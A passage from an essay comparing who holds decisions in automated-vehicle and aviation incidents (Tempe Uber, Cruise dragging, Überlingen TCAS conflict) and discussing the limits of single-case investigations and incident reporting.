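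NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone had been streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before impact. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to deal with their growing complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

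The courts dealt with only one of these parties. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was plainly at fault, but the result closely fits Elish's argument about moral crumple zones, since Uber chose the pause, the late alarm and the single operator.

### San Francisco, October 2023: pulling over after a collision

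On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the law firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the vehicle was supposed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

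The system both made the decision and carried it out, and its default after this type of collision was to move. Moving is usually a good default because it clears the traffic lane, but it is dangerous after a collision with a person because that person's location may be unknown.

The car should have stayed still until someone had looked under it and decided what to do next. Waiting would have blocked a lane, but even a small chance of crushing someone outweighed that, and the chance was not small because the car had just hit something. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay put in similar cases.

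The question is still open for other fleets. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says that its vehicles alert staff to a possible collision within about a tenth of a second, and that the driving system is designed to pull over after a collision "with or without this confirmation". The letter does not mention exceptions, but there may well be some. In Santa Monica, the vehicle moved to the kerb only when an agent directed it there.

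### Überlingen: two authorities at once

In each of the road cases, one party's decision determined what the vehicle did, but near Überlingen in southern Germany, two sources gave contradictory instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Both had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

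Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the sequence in its 2004 report. About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

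The controller did not know which instructions TCAS had issued to either crew, because it did not send them to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken the main telephone line out of service and reduced the functions of a system that warns controllers of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried to phone him but could not get through.

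The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Under the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. This could have happened even if the Tupolev's crew was careful and the controller's plan was reasonable.

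The crews had no clear rule about which instruction should prevail. The BFU found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual presented air traffic control as the most important protection and TCAS as an addition to it.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, made it explicit that pilots must immediately follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

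Ranking the machine first makes sense in this narrow case because it updates its picture of the other aircraft about once a second, faster than the controller's radar did, and coordinates the two manoeuvres. The controller can see more of the surrounding traffic, but this helps little with a few seconds left. Both crews can also apply the rule without talking to each other. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself.

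A similar conflict between authorities is emerging with road vehicles. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a vehicle may have a four-way-stop rule, an answer from a remote agent and a hand signal from a police officer. If the officer tells the car to stay and the agent tells it to go, someone must have decided beforehand which one it obeys.

### The five events side by side

| Event | Who held the decision | Default without an answer or intervention | What happened | Better outcome |
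|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2026 | A remote agent, it appears | Probably to stay stopped | A wrong answer released the vehicle | No action until the bus had folded in its stop arms |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Remote agents, for vehicles that had asked | Wait for an answer | Vehicles blocked junctions | System executes at most junctions; managers suspend trips earlier |
| Tempe, 2018 | The operator, without an alert | No emergency braking for one second | The car barely slowed before impact | System executes by braking |
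| San Francisco, Cruise, 2023 | The system | Pull over | The taxi dragged a pedestrian | No action until a person had checked |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Two crews, under conflicting instructions | Each crew chose which authority to obey | Both aircraft descended | Both crews carry out the TCAS instructions |

Each of the three outcomes would have been right in at least one of these events. A general policy of asking a person would have helped with the Cruise taxi, but it would have made no difference to the Tempe crash and would have lengthened the queue during the blackout.

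### What a single case can establish

An investigation can establish how a failure happened with a certainty that averages cannot provide. One well-documented event is enough to prove that a vehicle can accept a wrong answer about a school bus, or that a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can drag someone along the road. An investigation can also show where the failure occurred. In Austin, the same violation came from a planning error in the autumn and from an agent's answer in January, and a table of violations would have counted both alike.

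A proven mechanism can still be very rare. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because the company had only one event to work from. The published account of the 12 January violation in Austin describes the exchange with an agent, but there is no figure for how many of the other violations involved an agent.

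In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets came within about 135 metres of each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and the other followed a TCAS instruction to descend. About 100 people were injured. The same mechanism led to the Überlingen collision 17 months later, and the international rule had not changed in the meantime. The lack of any measure to prevent a recurrence mattered more than how often such events happened.

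Investigators also depend on the records they receive. After the Cruise collision, California's DMV said that the company had not shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash. Waymo treated the number of blackout stops as confidential, then disclosed it three weeks later. NTSB investigators can demand more than the public can, but they can't get a record of what a vehicle would have done without an agent if the company didn't store one.

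The largest gap is the errors that people prevented. When a vehicle's software cannot determine whether a school bus's lights are on and an agent correctly answers that they are, there is no police video or complaint. Suppose agents answer 10,000 questions about school buses in a year, preventing 300 mistakes by the vehicle and causing 3 new ones. Investigators would probably hear only about the 3, and a regulator who read their reports might conclude that the agents should be removed, which would allow the other 300 to happen.

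The opposite error is just as possible. If the vehicles would have stayed still in nearly all of those 300 cases anyway, the agents added very little, and the main effect of asking them was the 3 violations.

Aviation collects some of the missing evidence through confidential reports. Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which American pilots, controllers and others can report close calls, including their own mistakes, with some protection from penalties. Remote agents could use a similar system to report wrong answers they caught before sending and bad proposals they refused. Because reporting is voluntary, it still wouldn't show how often such cases occur, but it would add cases that ended well.
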